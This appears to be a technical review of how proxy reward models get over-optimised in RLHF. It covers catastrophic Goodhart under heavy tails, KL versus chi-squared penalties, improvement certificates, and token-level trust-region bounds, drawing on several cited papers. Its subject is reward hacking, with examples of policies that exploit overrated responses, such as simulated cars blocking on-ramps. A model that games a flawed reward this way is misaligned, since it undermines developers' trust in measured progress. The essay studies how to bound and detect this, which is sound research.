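Whether a KL guarantee applies depends on how heavy the tails of the proxy scores are. Kwa and colleagues call a distribution of scores heavy-tailed if the probability of a score above T shrinks more slowly than e^(−aT) for every positive a. Power laws and lognormal distributions are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are not.

Their main theorem says that if the proxy score has a heavy upper tail and a finite mean under the reference policy, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has an expected proxy score above M and a KL below ε. The proof constructs one. Choose a constant c and a high threshold T. Raise the total probability of scores above T to c/T, leaving their relative probabilities unchanged, and scale everything else down to make room. The promoted responses all score more than T, so the average rises by roughly c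 or more. The KL is at most about

(c / T) × log(1 / P(score above T)).

Because the tail is heavy, the logarithm eventually falls below a × T for any positive a. The KL is then below a × c, and since a can be arbitrarily small, the KL approaches zero as T grows.

For example, suppose scores follow a power law, with the probability of a score above T equal to 1/T³ for every T of at least 1, and let c = 10.

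| Threshold T | Probability above T, before | Probability above T, after | Gain in average score | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^−9 | 0.01 | about 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^−18 | 0.00001 | about 15 | 0.0003 |

The gain is the same in both rows, but KL falls by a factor of about 500 from the first row to the second, while chi-squared rises from about 100,000 to 100 million. This power law has a finite variance, so the chi-squared guarantee applies, and a small limit on chi-squared would rule out both policy changes.

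Kwa and colleagues extend the theorem from distributions of scores to language models. A language model generates a response by only appending tokens, and the score depends only on the finished text. Any distribution over complete responses therefore corresponds to some policy that writes one token at a time, so token-by-token generation doesn't rule out the construction.

No coefficient β makes a KL penalty strong enough, because a policy can gain arbitrarily large proxy reward with almost no KL divergence. The penalised objective therefore has no maximum. This outcome is called *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The proxy score rises without limit while true reward stays about where it was, since the policy has changed only a fraction c/T of its responses.

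The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning finds them. The authors think training would more likely increase both the score and the KL. The theorem also needs the tail to stay heavy at arbitrarily high scores. A real reward model has a highest score, but the same trade is available up to that score.

With light tails, KL does give a guarantee. If E_π0[e^(λ(r̂ − μ))] is finite for even one positive λ (μ now being the mean proxy score), the inequality behind the sub-Gaussian result caps the gain at

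(KL + log E_π0[e^(λ(r̂ − μ))]) / λ.

Kwa and colleagues prove that the upper bound on the gain also shrinks to zero as KL does. They also prove that the best policy under a KL penalty with weight β attains arbitrarily high true reward as β approaches zero, provided that true reward has no upper limit and that true reward and the proxy error are independent and light-tailed.

That theorem relies heavily on the independence assumption. The paper gives an example in which the error has light tails and averages zero at every level of true reward, yet selecting on the proxy stops helping. True reward follows a standard normal distribution. The error is zero unless true reward lies between −1 and 1, where it follows a normal distribution with variance 4. At a high enough threshold, nearly every response that passes is a mediocre one with a large error, so the expected true reward of the selected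 responses never gets far above 1.

### How heavy are the tails of real reward models?

Kwa and colleagues measured the distribution of scores from two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, each 1,024 tokens long, and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter responses generated by Llama 7B-chat. The OpenAssistant scores on random tokens and the Starling scores on generated text were both approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to classify, with a heavier tail than a normal distribution and one outlier. The generated text is the more relevant test because it comes from a plausible reference policy.

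Sampling 16,000 responses gives little information about events much rarer than one in 16,000. The paper therefore also reports a direct search for high-scoring token sequences, using an optimisation method developed to find adversarial prompts. The best sequence it found scored only 2.24, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL of about 13.35 and would gain only about 0.026 in average score. Llama could gain far more for the same KL by favouring its own high-scoring responses. The search therefore found none of the extreme scores at low KL that the heavy-tail theorem needs, though the paper notes that a stronger search might have.

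These measurements date from 2024, cover small models, and are of scores rather than errors. The authors argue that light-tailed scores strongly suggest light-tailed errors, because heavy-tailed errors could produce light-tailed scores only if a second heavy tail cancelled them out.

Two papers from 2026 are indirectly relevant to this question. Zhang and colleagues cite Kwa and colleagues for heavy tails in reward-model scores, although Kwa and colleagues' measurements suggest light tails. In their own experiments, Zhang and colleagues either make the tails heavy on purpose or attack the reward model with chosen tokens. In both settings, they report that a higher-order Rényi penalty restrained extreme scores better than KL did and kept the proxy closer to a stronger reward model that stood in for true reward. These results are evidence about what to do if tails are heavy, but not about how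 often they are.

Aouad and colleagues trained proxy reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled the comparisons, and its scores served as the true reward. For each proxy, they found the highest true reward that best-of-n selection could reach with n up to 8,192. If the true rewards of responses are normally distributed, this peak should grow with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. That formula fitted well, with R² (the share of variation explained) between 0.95 and 0.99. Growth with log M, which exponential tails would suggest, fitted nearly as well. For the smallest model and noiseless labels, R² was 0.990 with log M and 0.992 with √log M, so the experiment can't distinguish normal tails from exponential ones with much confidence. It also concerns only the 70B model's rewards, and the proxy's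 errors could have different tails.

In their model, the gain in true reward is at most σ × √(2 × KL), and a separate cap that grows with log M applies at any KL. Beyond a KL of about log M, further drift cannot increase the true reward, so they recommend letting the KL limit grow with the logarithm of the amount of preference data.

### Chi-squared and an imperfect reward model

The caps so far limit how much one reward can change. Chi-squared also limits how far a reward model's accuracy can deteriorate as the policy drifts, which is the argument in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. Developers fit the reward model to responses from π0, so the fit can make the mean squared error small under π0 and says nothing directly about other policies. By Cauchy–Schwarz,

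E_π[|e(y)|] = E_π0[t(y) × |e(y)|] ≤ √(1 + chi-squared) × √(E_π0[e(y)²]).

The paper applies this to differences in score between pairs of responses. A small KL does not give a comparable guarantee, because a policy can reach a very rare response with a large error while adding little to the KL.

The two penalties also lead to policies of different shapes. With a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to e^(r̂/β). With a chi-squared penalty, the density ratio is linear in the score and stops at zero:

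t(y) = 1 + (r̂(y) − k) / (2β), or 0 if that is negative,

where the constant k makes the probabilities sum to 1. A response with an outlying score therefore gains far less from it. If scores run from 0 to R_max, the paper shows that the density ratio can reach the order of e^(R_max/β) with KL but only about 1 + R_max/β with a penalty that combines chi-squared and KL.

A model with four possible responses illustrates the difference. A safe response has reference probability ½ and true reward ½. Two rare responses have probability 1/(2n) each, one excellent (reward 1) and the other worthless (reward 0). The last response is common and also worthless. A developer collects n comparisons. With n = 100, there is about a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, in which case the developer cannot tell from the data which of the two is excellent. If the fitted reward model ranks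 them in the wrong order, a KL penalty puts at most 83% of probability on the safe response for any β, because a small β shifts probability to the overrated response and a large β leaves too much on the common worthless one. A chi-squared penalty with β = 0.05 puts 97% on the safe response.

This is a strong argument for chi-squared over KL, but the paper's guarantee still needs bounded rewards. Its error term contains a factor of e^(2 × R_max), where R_max is the assumed maximum of the true reward. With R_max = 5, the factor is about 22,000. According to the paper, this factor comes from the Bradley–Terry model itself. Chi-squared therefore removes the need for a bounded range when limiting how far an average can move, but the range matters again when the reward is learned from comparisons.

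Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, avoid a range altogether by assuming only that the proxy and true reward have a positive correlation ρ under the reference policy. Their theorem gives a lower limit on the change in true reward. Measure each reward gap in standard deviations of its own reward under π0. Then

true gap ≥ (1/ρ) × (proxy gap − √((1 − ρ²) × chi-squared)).

A short derivation uses linear regression. Under π0, the standardised proxy equals ρ times the standardised true reward plus a remainder with mean zero and variance 1 − ρ². Under π, the chi-squared cap limits the remainder's average to at most √((1 − ρ²) × chi-squared). Subtracting this bound from the proxy gap and dividing by ρ gives the theorem.

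With bounded scores (h = 1), the three-response example has ρ = 0.966. Suppose a policy moves 0.05 of probability from "ordinary" to "good". Its chi-squared is 0.028, and the theorem guarantees that expected true reward rises by at least 0.015. The actual rise is 0.02. If the policy moves the same probability to "exploit" instead, chi-squared is 2.5 and the lower limit is negative, so the theorem does not guarantee a rise, and true reward in fact falls. TV does not distinguish the two policies, because it is 0.05 for both.

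With raw scores (h = 50), "exploit", which makes up one response in a thousand, lowers the correlation from 0.966 to −0.06, and the theorem no longer applies. A developer who estimated the correlation from 200 samples would have an 82% chance of never drawing "exploit", and would then find a correlation of 1. A chi-squared penalty does not fix training on these scores either. With β at about 0.49, it holds "exploit" at 0.051 and raises "good" from 0.1 to 0.131. A KL penalty needs a β of 12.4 to hold "exploit" at the same level, and it leaves "good" at 0.098. Expected true reward is 0.527 with chi-squared and 0.514 with KL, both below the reference policy's 0.5395. Assuming finite variance is far weaker than assuming a finite range, but it still requires a developer to know something about responses too rare to sample.

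Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in five environments: three simulators (traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin dosing), a small gridworld, and RLHF with a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. In the simulators a policy acts over many steps, so they measured drift both by the policy's choices within each state and by how often it reaches each state or takes each action there. These measures coincide for a chatbot that gives a single response. The table shows median true reward over five training runs, using the best variant and coefficient for each divergence.

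| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 7.07 | 9.17 |

In every environment, training without a penalty ended with lower true reward than the reference policy, and training with either penalty ended with higher. The chi-squared penalty did better than KL in four environments, but the difference was clear only in the gridworld. In RLHF the difference was 0.13, while the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27, so five runs are too few to show that chi-squared is better on average. Its results varied less between runs (a standard deviation of 0.07), and the authors report that it tended to work over a wider range of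 coefficients. The wider range may be the more useful advantage, because the table shows each method at the coefficient that gave the highest true reward, and a developer who cannot observe true reward has no direct way to find that coefficient.

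## Whose range counts: the proxy's, the true reward's or the error's?

The inequality |reward gap| ≤ range × TV holds for any number attached to a response, so a developer who limits TV can use it three times. For the true reward, it caps how far quality can fall or rise. For the proxy, it caps how far the measured score can rise. For the proxy error e = r̂ − r, it caps how far the proxy and the true reward can drift apart beyond the difference they started with. Write M for the range of the error, which is the largest value of e minus the smallest over all responses to the prompt. The gap in expected error is the proxy gap minus the true gap, so

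|proxy gap − true gap| ≤ M × TV.

In the three-response example, the proxy matches the true reward except on "exploit", where the true reward is 0 and the error equals h. M is therefore 1 with bounded scores and 50 with raw ones. The table shows the three caps for the policy that moves 0.05 of probability from "ordinary" to "exploit".

| | Range, bounded scores | Cap | Actual change | Range, raw scores | Cap | Actual change |
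|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.9 | 0.045 | −0.025 | 0.9 | 0.045 | −0.025 |
| Proxy reward | 0.5 | 0.025 | +0.025 | 49.5 | 2.475 | +2.475 |
| Proxy error | 1 | 0.05 | +0.05 | 50 | 2.5 | +2.5 |

Bounding the raw scores cuts the apparent gain by a factor of 99 but does not change the loss of true reward.

### A floor for harm, a ceiling for gain

A developer can bound the proxy by editing the reward model's output, but this doesn't change any response's true reward. Suppose "exploit" is dangerous medical advice with a true reward of −1,000, and the reward model still scores it 1. Moving 0.05 of probability to it raises the proxy by 0.025, as before, but lowers expected true reward by about 50.

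Only one end of each range matters here. The most damaging policy within TV ≤ δ takes probability from the best responses and gives it to the worst one, so

largest loss of true reward = δ × (average true reward of the best δ of π0 − lowest true reward).

The "best δ of π0" is the set of highest-reward responses with total probability δ under the reference policy. This loss is finite if the true reward has a lower bound and a finite mean, even if it has no upper bound.

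Bounding the harm therefore requires a lower bound on the true reward, just as bounding the apparent gain requires an upper bound on the proxy. Developers can estimate the average in this formula by sampling from the reference policy, but the samples may miss the response with the lowest true reward.

Some tasks have a floor by definition. If the true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a TV limit of 0.05 means accuracy can fall by at most five percentage points, however bad the reward model is. A floor is harder to justify for a general assistant. A developer could define the true reward as an expert's rating between 0 and 1, but a useless reply and a harmful one might then both get 0, in which case the bound would limit the fall in the average rating but not the amount of harm.

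In the traffic simulator used by Laidlaw and colleagues, the proxy is the average speed of the vehicles, which has a natural upper limit, and the true reward is minus their total commute time, which has no lower limit. When the researchers trained a policy on the proxy with no penalty, the autonomous cars blocked the on-ramps. Highway traffic then moved freely and average speed rose, but the cars on the ramps could wait arbitrarily long.

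### The improvement certificate

Rearranging the bound on the error gives a lower limit on the change in true reward:

true gain ≥ proxy gain − M × TV.

If the right-hand side is positive, the policy has improved, and the developer knows this without measuring quality directly. We can therefore call the inequality an *improvement certificate*. Using it requires the TV, a value for M and the proxy gain, which is easy to estimate.

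The proxy gain is at most the proxy's range times TV, so the right-hand side is at most (range(r̂) − M) × TV. It can be positive only if M is smaller than the proxy's range.

The proxy gain equals TV times the difference between the average score of the responses that gained probability and the average score of those that lost it, where each response is weighted by the amount it gained or lost. The certificate is positive exactly when this difference exceeds M. Similarly, if one response outscores another by more than M, it must have the higher true reward, because errors can account for at most M of the difference.

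TV multiplies both terms, so a smaller TV reduces the possible loss but does not by itself make a negative certificate positive. A tighter limit on TV can help indirectly if the optimiser then keeps only the changes with the largest differences in score.

With bounded scores, the example has M = 1 and a proxy range of 0.5, so the certificate is never positive. The harmless policy that moves 0.05 of probability from "ordinary" to "good" has a proxy gain of 0.02 and a certificate of 0.02 − 0.05 = −0.03, although true reward rises by 0.02. The correlation-based guarantee of the previous section does prove an improvement for this policy. If the developers retrain the reward model and "exploit" then scores only 0.2, M falls to 0.2 and the certificate for the same policy becomes 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01, half the gain in true reward.

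One bad response to a prompt is enough to prevent the certificate from proving that any policy increases the expected true reward on that prompt, even a policy that never produces that response. Suppose the highest-scoring response is truly no better than the lowest-scoring one, as in the usual form of over-optimisation, where a worthless response gets the top score. The two scores differ by the proxy's whole range, but the top response's true reward is no higher, so the errors differ by at least that range and M is at least as large.

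A negative certificate still bounds the loss, sometimes more tightly than the true reward's range does. For the policy that moves 0.05 probability to "exploit", the range allows a loss of up to 0.045. The certificate is 0.025 − 0.05 = −0.025 with bounded scores and 2.475 − 2.5 = −0.025 with raw ones, and the actual loss is 0.025.

*Beyond Imitation* contains a published version of this inequality:

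true gain ≥ proxy gain − 2H × (largest absolute error per token),

where H is the number of tokens in a response. It replaces the distance between the two policies with the largest value that distance can take, so the term subtracted is the same however little the policy has moved. The paper concludes that raising the proxy safely improves the true objective "once the proxy is accurate enough". That is a demanding condition. With 500 tokens and errors of up to 0.01 per token, the proxy has to rise by more than 10 before the inequality proves anything. The paper's own proxy is the logarithm of the ratio between a token's probabilities under two saved versions of a model, which has no fixed upper limit.

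This version also uses twice the largest absolute error where M would be enough. M is never larger than that, and it can be far smaller, because the scores' zero point is arbitrary and moving it changes the largest absolute error but not M.

### A positive certificate at a large distance

The certificate can be positive even when TV is close to 1, if the proxy's scores reach high enough. Mroueh studies best-of-n sampling and assumes that the proxy is within ε of the true reward on every response, so M is at most 2ε. The true gain is then at most the sub-Gaussian cap on the proxy gain plus 2ε times a bound on TV. Mroueh also states that a similar lower limit holds, with the error term subtracted, if the proxy's upper tail is heavy enough.

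The table gives the true gain that the certificate guarantees when scores under the reference policy are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Samples n | Average proxy score of the winner | TV | Guaranteed gain, M = 2 | Guaranteed gain, M = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.78 | 0.21 | −1.35 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.945 | 0.62 | −1.27 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.999 | 1.85 | −0.14 |
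| 100,000 | 4.38 | 0.9999 | 2.38 | 0.38 |

If the proxy is never wrong by more than one standard deviation in either direction (M = 2), selecting the best of 16 samples provably improves the true reward. If it can be wrong by up to two standard deviations (M = 4), proving an improvement takes more than 10,000 samples. A large enough n still guarantees an improvement, because the proxy gain keeps growing with n while the errors can offset at most M of it.

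Normally distributed scores have no maximum, though. If the scores are unbounded and the error is bounded by ε, then the true reward is unbounded too, and the highest-scoring responses have true rewards within ε of their scores. Assuming a bounded error therefore rules out the case developers worry about, in which a worthless response gets an extreme score.

### Distance does not rank policies by risk

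Wahi states the bound on the error with KL in place of TV. The increase in expected error between π0 and π is at most

M × √(KL(π ‖ π0) / 2).

The paper states that this result doesn't guarantee any improvement on the task and can be loose. If both rewards lie between 0 and 1, M is at most 2, but the expected error always lies between −1 and 1. If the expected error starts at 0 and we know only that M is at most 2, the bound is vacuous once KL reaches 0.5. A 500-token response reaches that at an average of 0.001 per token.

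A policy further from the reference can also have a smaller error, as Wahi shows with an example of three outputs. The reference policy gives each output a probability of 1/3. The true reward is 0 for all three, but the proxy wrongly scores the second output 1. Wahi compares a policy far from the reference with one very close to it.

| | Far policy | Near policy |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.7, 0.15, 0.15 | 1/3, 0.4, 4/15 |
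| KL | 0.280 | 0.013 |
| TV | 11/30 ≈ 0.367 | 1/15 ≈ 0.067 |
| Expected error | 0.15 | 0.4 |
| Change from the reference policy's 1/3 | −0.183 | +0.067 |
| Cap from TV, M × TV | 0.367 | 0.067 |
| Cap from KL, M × √(KL/2) | 0.374 | 0.082 |

Wahi compares two sets of policies, one containing the reference policy and the far policy, the other containing the reference policy and the near policy. The largest expected error is smaller in the set with the far policy (1/3, attained by the reference policy) than in the set with the near policy (0.4).

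The near policy meets the TV bound exactly. It moves 1/15 of probability from an output with error 0 to the output with error 1, so the expected error rises by the full M per unit of probability moved. The far policy moves more than five times as much probability, but away from the overrated output. The bound depends only on how much probability a policy moves. Maximising the proxy tends to move probability towards overrated outputs, because among equally good outputs, those with the largest positive error have the highest proxy reward.

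A second illustration in the same paper shows how cautious the certificate is. It has five outputs, with these values:

| Output | Reference probability | True reward | Proxy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| c | 0.16 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |

M and the proxy's range are both 1, so no policy can have a positive certificate. Yet best-of-n selection on this proxy at first raises expected true reward, from 0.3085 to a peak of about 0.680 at n = 8. Expected true reward then falls towards 0.1 as selection concentrates on the top-scoring output. The certificate is −0.16 at n = 8, where the actual change is +0.37, and −0.30 at n = 4,096, where the actual change is −0.21. A developer who relied on the certificate would reject both policies, including the one that more than doubles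 expected true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that their correlation-based guarantee has a similar weakness, since in some environments a policy is better under both rewards but the guarantee is never positive.

Wahi tries a second proxy, which gives the worthless output "a" a score of 0.9. Optimising it lowers true reward from the start. Half of the reference policy's responses are "a", so a developer who labelled even a handful of samples would notice this error. Output "e" appears once in 200 samples, so its error is much easier to miss.

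### Is a uniform bound on the error realistic?

If M is finite, the proxy's error never exceeds a fixed amount, once the scores have been shifted by a suitable constant. Laidlaw and colleagues note that some work on robust reinforcement learning assumes that proxy and true reward differ by at most a constant in every state, but they argue that in many realistic cases the difference can be arbitrarily large in certain states. Designers choose a proxy because it tracks their goal on the behaviour they have in mind. Average speed is a reasonable measure of traffic flow for human drivers, who rarely stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the designers had no reason to check whether it still measures flow when cars do.

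One reply is that M must be finite if both rewards are bounded. The error's range is at most the sum of the two ranges, so two rewards between 0 and 1 give M ≤ 2. Wahi says that a constant limit on the error always exists for bounded rewards but is useful only if it is informative. The reply is correct but limited. It rules out the "arbitrarily large" case whenever the true reward has both a floor and a ceiling.

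But this value of M is too large to help. Put it into the certificate:

proxy gain − (range of r + range of r̂) × TV.

The proxy gain is at most (range of r̂) × TV, so the whole expression is at most −(range of r) × TV. This is never better than the cap on harm from the true reward's range alone, so knowing only that both rewards are bounded adds nothing. To prove an improvement, the developer needs evidence that the proxy is accurate for every response.

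Laidlaw and colleagues use a tomato-watering gridworld, a small simulated garden, in which the error is bounded but large. The true reward depends on how many plants the robot has watered. The proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered. Both rewards are bounded because the garden is small. But if the robot stands in the sprinkler while every plant is dry, the proxy is at its highest and the true reward is at its lowest, so M is at least as large as the proxy's range.

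Labelling a sample of responses gives a developer only a lower bound on M. If the sample misses "exploit", as 200 draws from the reference policy usually do, the developer sees no errors, sets M to 0, and certifies a gain of 0.025 for the policy that moves 0.05 of probability to "exploit", when the true change is a loss of 0.025. Samples from the trained policy would expose the problem quickly, because one in twenty would be "exploit". But a developer who can label those samples can estimate the true gain directly and no longer needs the certificate.

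The training loss does not keep M small either. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, argue that the error can grow without limit even if the Bradley–Terry loss is perfectly minimised, because a comparison records which response a labeller preferred but not by how much. The claim fails if labellers choose with exactly the Bradley–Terry probabilities. Unlimited comparisons then determine the reward up to a constant, which does not affect M. The claim is more convincing when labellers always agree, and for responses that no labeller compared. The paper suggests collecting data on how strongly labellers prefer one response to another, so that training can restrict the error directly.

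A bound can use an average error that developers can measure instead of the largest error. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compare two policies trained with the same KL penalty, one on the true reward and one on the proxy. If both rewards are bounded, the policies' expected true rewards differ by at most a constant times the standard deviation of the true reward times the root mean square error, both taken under the reference policy. Rare errors add little to this average, so in the three-response example with bounded scores, the root mean square error is only 0.032.

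The constant depends on the penalty coefficient β, however, and it can be large when β is small. The same average error then does very different amounts of damage:

| β | Probability of "exploit" after training on the proxy | True reward, trained on the proxy | True reward, trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.023 | 0.824 | 0.843 |
| 0.05 | 0.069 | 0.837 | 0.899 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.004 | 0.900 |

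At the two larger values of β, training on the flawed proxy loses little expected reward and still leaves the policy well above the reference policy's 0.5395. At β = 0.01, the policy almost always produces "exploit". Because a KL penalty weights each response by e^(r̂/β), an error of only 0.1 multiplies a response's weight by about 22,000 at this β. A small average error is therefore reassuring only if the penalty is strong enough to keep the policy from concentrating on responses with unusually large errors.

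The same paper uses this result to explain why averaging several reward models helps. If their errors average out to zero at every response, the true reward of the trained policy approaches the ideal at a rate of 1/√n, where n is now the number of models. The paper acknowledges that this analysis excludes systematic biases. If every model overrates the same string of special characters, averaging reduces neither that error nor M.

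## What becomes of the bound when a response is written token by token?

A language model writes a response one token at a time. After each *prefix*, meaning the prompt and the tokens so far, the policy gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The *token TV* is the TV between two policies' next-token distributions after a given prefix, and the *sequence TV* is the TV between their distributions over complete responses. Training software compares policies one token at a time, but the cap on the reward gap uses sequence TV, so a developer who limits token TV has to know how it affects sequence TV.

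### How small differences add up

Let two policies write side by side. As long as their texts agree, draw the next two tokens with the coupling that makes them match as often as possible. The texts then split at that position with a probability equal to the token TV. Two complete responses can differ only if they split somewhere, so

sequence TV ≤ Σ_t E_π0[token TV at position t],

where the average is over the prefixes that π0 writes. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, prove the same inequality by algebra. Multiplying the right-hand side by the range of the reward gives a cap on the reward gap in terms of token TV.

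Suppose a response consists of two tokens, each "heads" or "tails". The reference policy chooses each token like the fair coin from the first section, and the new policy chooses heads with probability 0.6. The token TV is 0.1 at both positions, for a total of 0.2. The four possible responses each have probability 0.25 under the reference policy, and 0.36, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.16 under the new one, so the sequence TV is only 0.11. If the reward is 1 for two heads and 0 otherwise, its average rises from 0.25 to 0.36, an increase of exactly range × sequence TV.

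For long responses, the sum gives a small bound only if token TV is very small. To guarantee a sequence TV of at most 0.05 over 4,096 tokens, the average token TV must be at most 0.05 / 4,096, or about 0.000012. Multiplying the chances of agreement at each token loosens this requirement only slightly. If token TV never exceeds ε, sequence TV is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^4096, which allows ε to be about 0.0000125.

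Whether this per-token limit is too strict depends on the kind of change. Suppose the reference policy almost never writes a certain special character, and the new policy writes it with probability 0.0000125 at every position. About 5% of the new policy's responses then contain the character and almost none of the reference policy's do, so the sequence TV is about 0.05. Now suppose the new policy instead makes small adjustments between common tokens. The sequence KL is the sum of the expected token KLs, and Pinsker's inequality turns that sum into a bound on the sequence TV. A token that shifts from probability 0.5 to 0.5 + ε has a KL of about 2ε², so the sequence TV is at most about ε × √4,096 = 64ε. Keeping it within 0.05 then allows a token TV of about 0.0008, which is 64 times the stricter limit. A policy that uses rare strings to exploit a reward model resembles the first case.

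A developer can also skip the sum and estimate sequence TV from samples, using the identity

TV(π, π0) = E_π0[max(0, 1 − π(y) / π0(y))].

It holds because the average equals the total probability that responses lose. The quantity being averaged lies between 0 and 1, so 10,000 responses from the reference policy give an estimate with a standard error of at most 0.005. This checks an existing policy and doesn't determine which tokens the optimiser should leave alone.

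### The performance difference lemma

Reinforcement learning has an exact formula for how token-by-token changes affect the final reward. Qi and colleagues credit it to Kakade and Langford (2002). Let V(s) be the average final reward when the old policy completes a response from prefix s. The *advantage* of a token a is the amount by which adding it changes this expectation:

A(s, a) = V(s followed by a) − V(s).

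The *performance difference lemma* states that the reward gap is the new policy's expected total advantage:

E_π[r(y)] − E_old[r(y)] = E_π[Σ_t A(s_t, y_t)].

In the proof, the intermediate values of V in the sum cancel. This leaves V of the finished response, which is r(y), minus V of the prompt alone, which is the old policy's expected reward.

In the example with two coins, a first token of "heads" raises the chance of two heads from 0.25 to 0.5, so its advantage is 0.25. A first token of "tails" lowers the chance to 0, so its advantage is −0.25. The new policy's average advantage on the first token is 0.6 × 0.25 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05. After a first "heads", the second token has an advantage of 0.5 for "heads" and −0.5 for "tails", which averages 0.1 under the new policy. After a first "tails", the second token's advantage is always 0 because two heads are no longer possible. The new policy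 starts with "heads" with probability 0.6, so the total is 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.11, as before.

The lemma doesn't require a bounded reward, but every TV bound built on it does. At any prefix, the old policy's average advantage is zero, because V(s) is the average expected reward over that policy's tokens. The new policy's average advantage therefore equals the difference between the two policies' average advantages, which is at most the range of the advantage times the token TV. V always lies between the lowest and highest reward, so the advantage at one prefix has a range no larger than the reward's. Summing over positions gives the reward's range times the sum of token TVs again. If the reward has no ceiling, a single token can have an arbitrarily large advantage. In the three-response example, the token that opens "exploit" has an advantage close to h, the proxy score of "exploit".

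### The objective that training uses

The lemma averages over prefixes that the new policy writes, but during an update the developer only has samples from the rollout policy. Training therefore maximises a *surrogate objective*, which keeps the advantages and takes the prefixes from the rollout policy. With a single reward at the end of the response, it is

L(π) = E_roll[r(y) × Σ_t (π(y_t | s_t) / π_roll(y_t | s_t) − 1)].

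In the coin example, the surrogate weights the second position by the old probability of a first "heads" (0.5) instead of the new one (0.6), so it gives 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10, while the true gap is 0.11. Theorists want to bound this error, here 0.01, because an update that raises the surrogate by more than its possible error must also raise the expected reward. Such a bound limits the error in the surrogate's estimate of the change in expected reward, whereas range × TV limits the change itself.

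The classical result comes from trust region policy optimisation (TRPO, 2015) and constrained policy optimisation (2017), two reinforcement learning methods for tasks of unlimited length. Future rewards count less by a factor γ per step, and

gap in return ≥ surrogate − c × ξ × γ / (1 − γ)² × (largest token TV)².

Here ξ is the largest absolute advantage, which bounded rewards keep finite. Qi and colleagues give the constant c as 2, while Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization*, give it as 4. A direct calculation also gives 4. The average advantage at any prefix is at most 2ξ × token TV in absolute value, and after t steps the two policies' state distributions differ by at most t × token TV. Doubling the product of these two bounds and taking its discounted sum over all steps gives the factor of 4.

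Language models are usually trained without a discount, so γ is 1 and the formula divides by zero. Qi and colleagues therefore derive two versions for responses of at most T tokens, with ξ now the largest absolute reward:

- reward gap ≥ L(π) − 2ξ × T(T − 1) × (largest token TV)²;
- reward gap ≥ L(π) − 4ξ × (expected sum of token TVs along a response).

For the coins, ξ is 1 and T is 2. The first version gives a lower bound on the gain of 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06, and the second gives a lower bound of 0.10 − 0.8 = −0.7.

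The paper recommends the second version for long responses because it avoids the factor T². But this version can never prove an improvement. The average absolute difference between a token's probability ratio and 1 is twice the token TV, so the surrogate is at most 2ξ times the sum of token TVs. The bound then subtracts 4ξ times the same sum, which leaves at most −2ξ times the sum. The plain cap on the reward gap already limits the loss to 2ξ times the sum, without any surrogate.

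The first version can prove an improvement only within a very small trust region. Since L(π) is at most 2ξ × T × (largest token TV), the right-hand side can be positive only if the largest token TV is below 1 / (T − 1), or about 0.00024 for 4,096 tokens. Training runs in the same paper use thresholds of 0.15 to 0.2. The formula subtracts about 21 million from the surrogate for a response of 16,384 tokens (the longest in the paper's main experiments), a token TV of 0.2 and a reward of at most 1.

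### Bounds of 1,677, 8.2 and 4.1

Li and colleagues try to reduce the error term. They compare several bounds, assuming a reward between 0 and 1, a response of 4,096 tokens and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at each token.

| Bound on the surrogate's error | What it adds | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | | 1,677 |
| Coupling | caps the drift between prefixes at 1 | 113.8 |
| Pinsker-marginal | lets that drift grow with the square root of the position | 35.0 |
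| Mixed, from KL | a sequence KL of 0.01 | 8.2 |
| Mixed, from TV | a sequence TV of 0.05 and a largest token TV of 0.005 | 4.1 |

All five bounds multiply, at each position, the possible change in average advantage by the possible difference between the two policies' prefixes. The classical bound lets this difference grow by the same amount with every token, reaching about 29 by the end of the response, although a TV can't exceed 1. Most of the reduction comes from correcting this. The last two bounds use information about the whole response. A sequence KL of 0.01 means the average token's KL is about 40 times smaller than the permitted maximum.

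Li and colleagues call 1,677 vacuous because the reward cannot exceed 1, and they call their own guarantee non-vacuous. By the same standard, 8.2 and 4.1 are vacuous too. One could reply that these figures bound the surrogate's error rather than the reward gap. The surrogate is a sum over 4,096 positions and can exceed 1, so an error bound of 4.1 might still rule something out.

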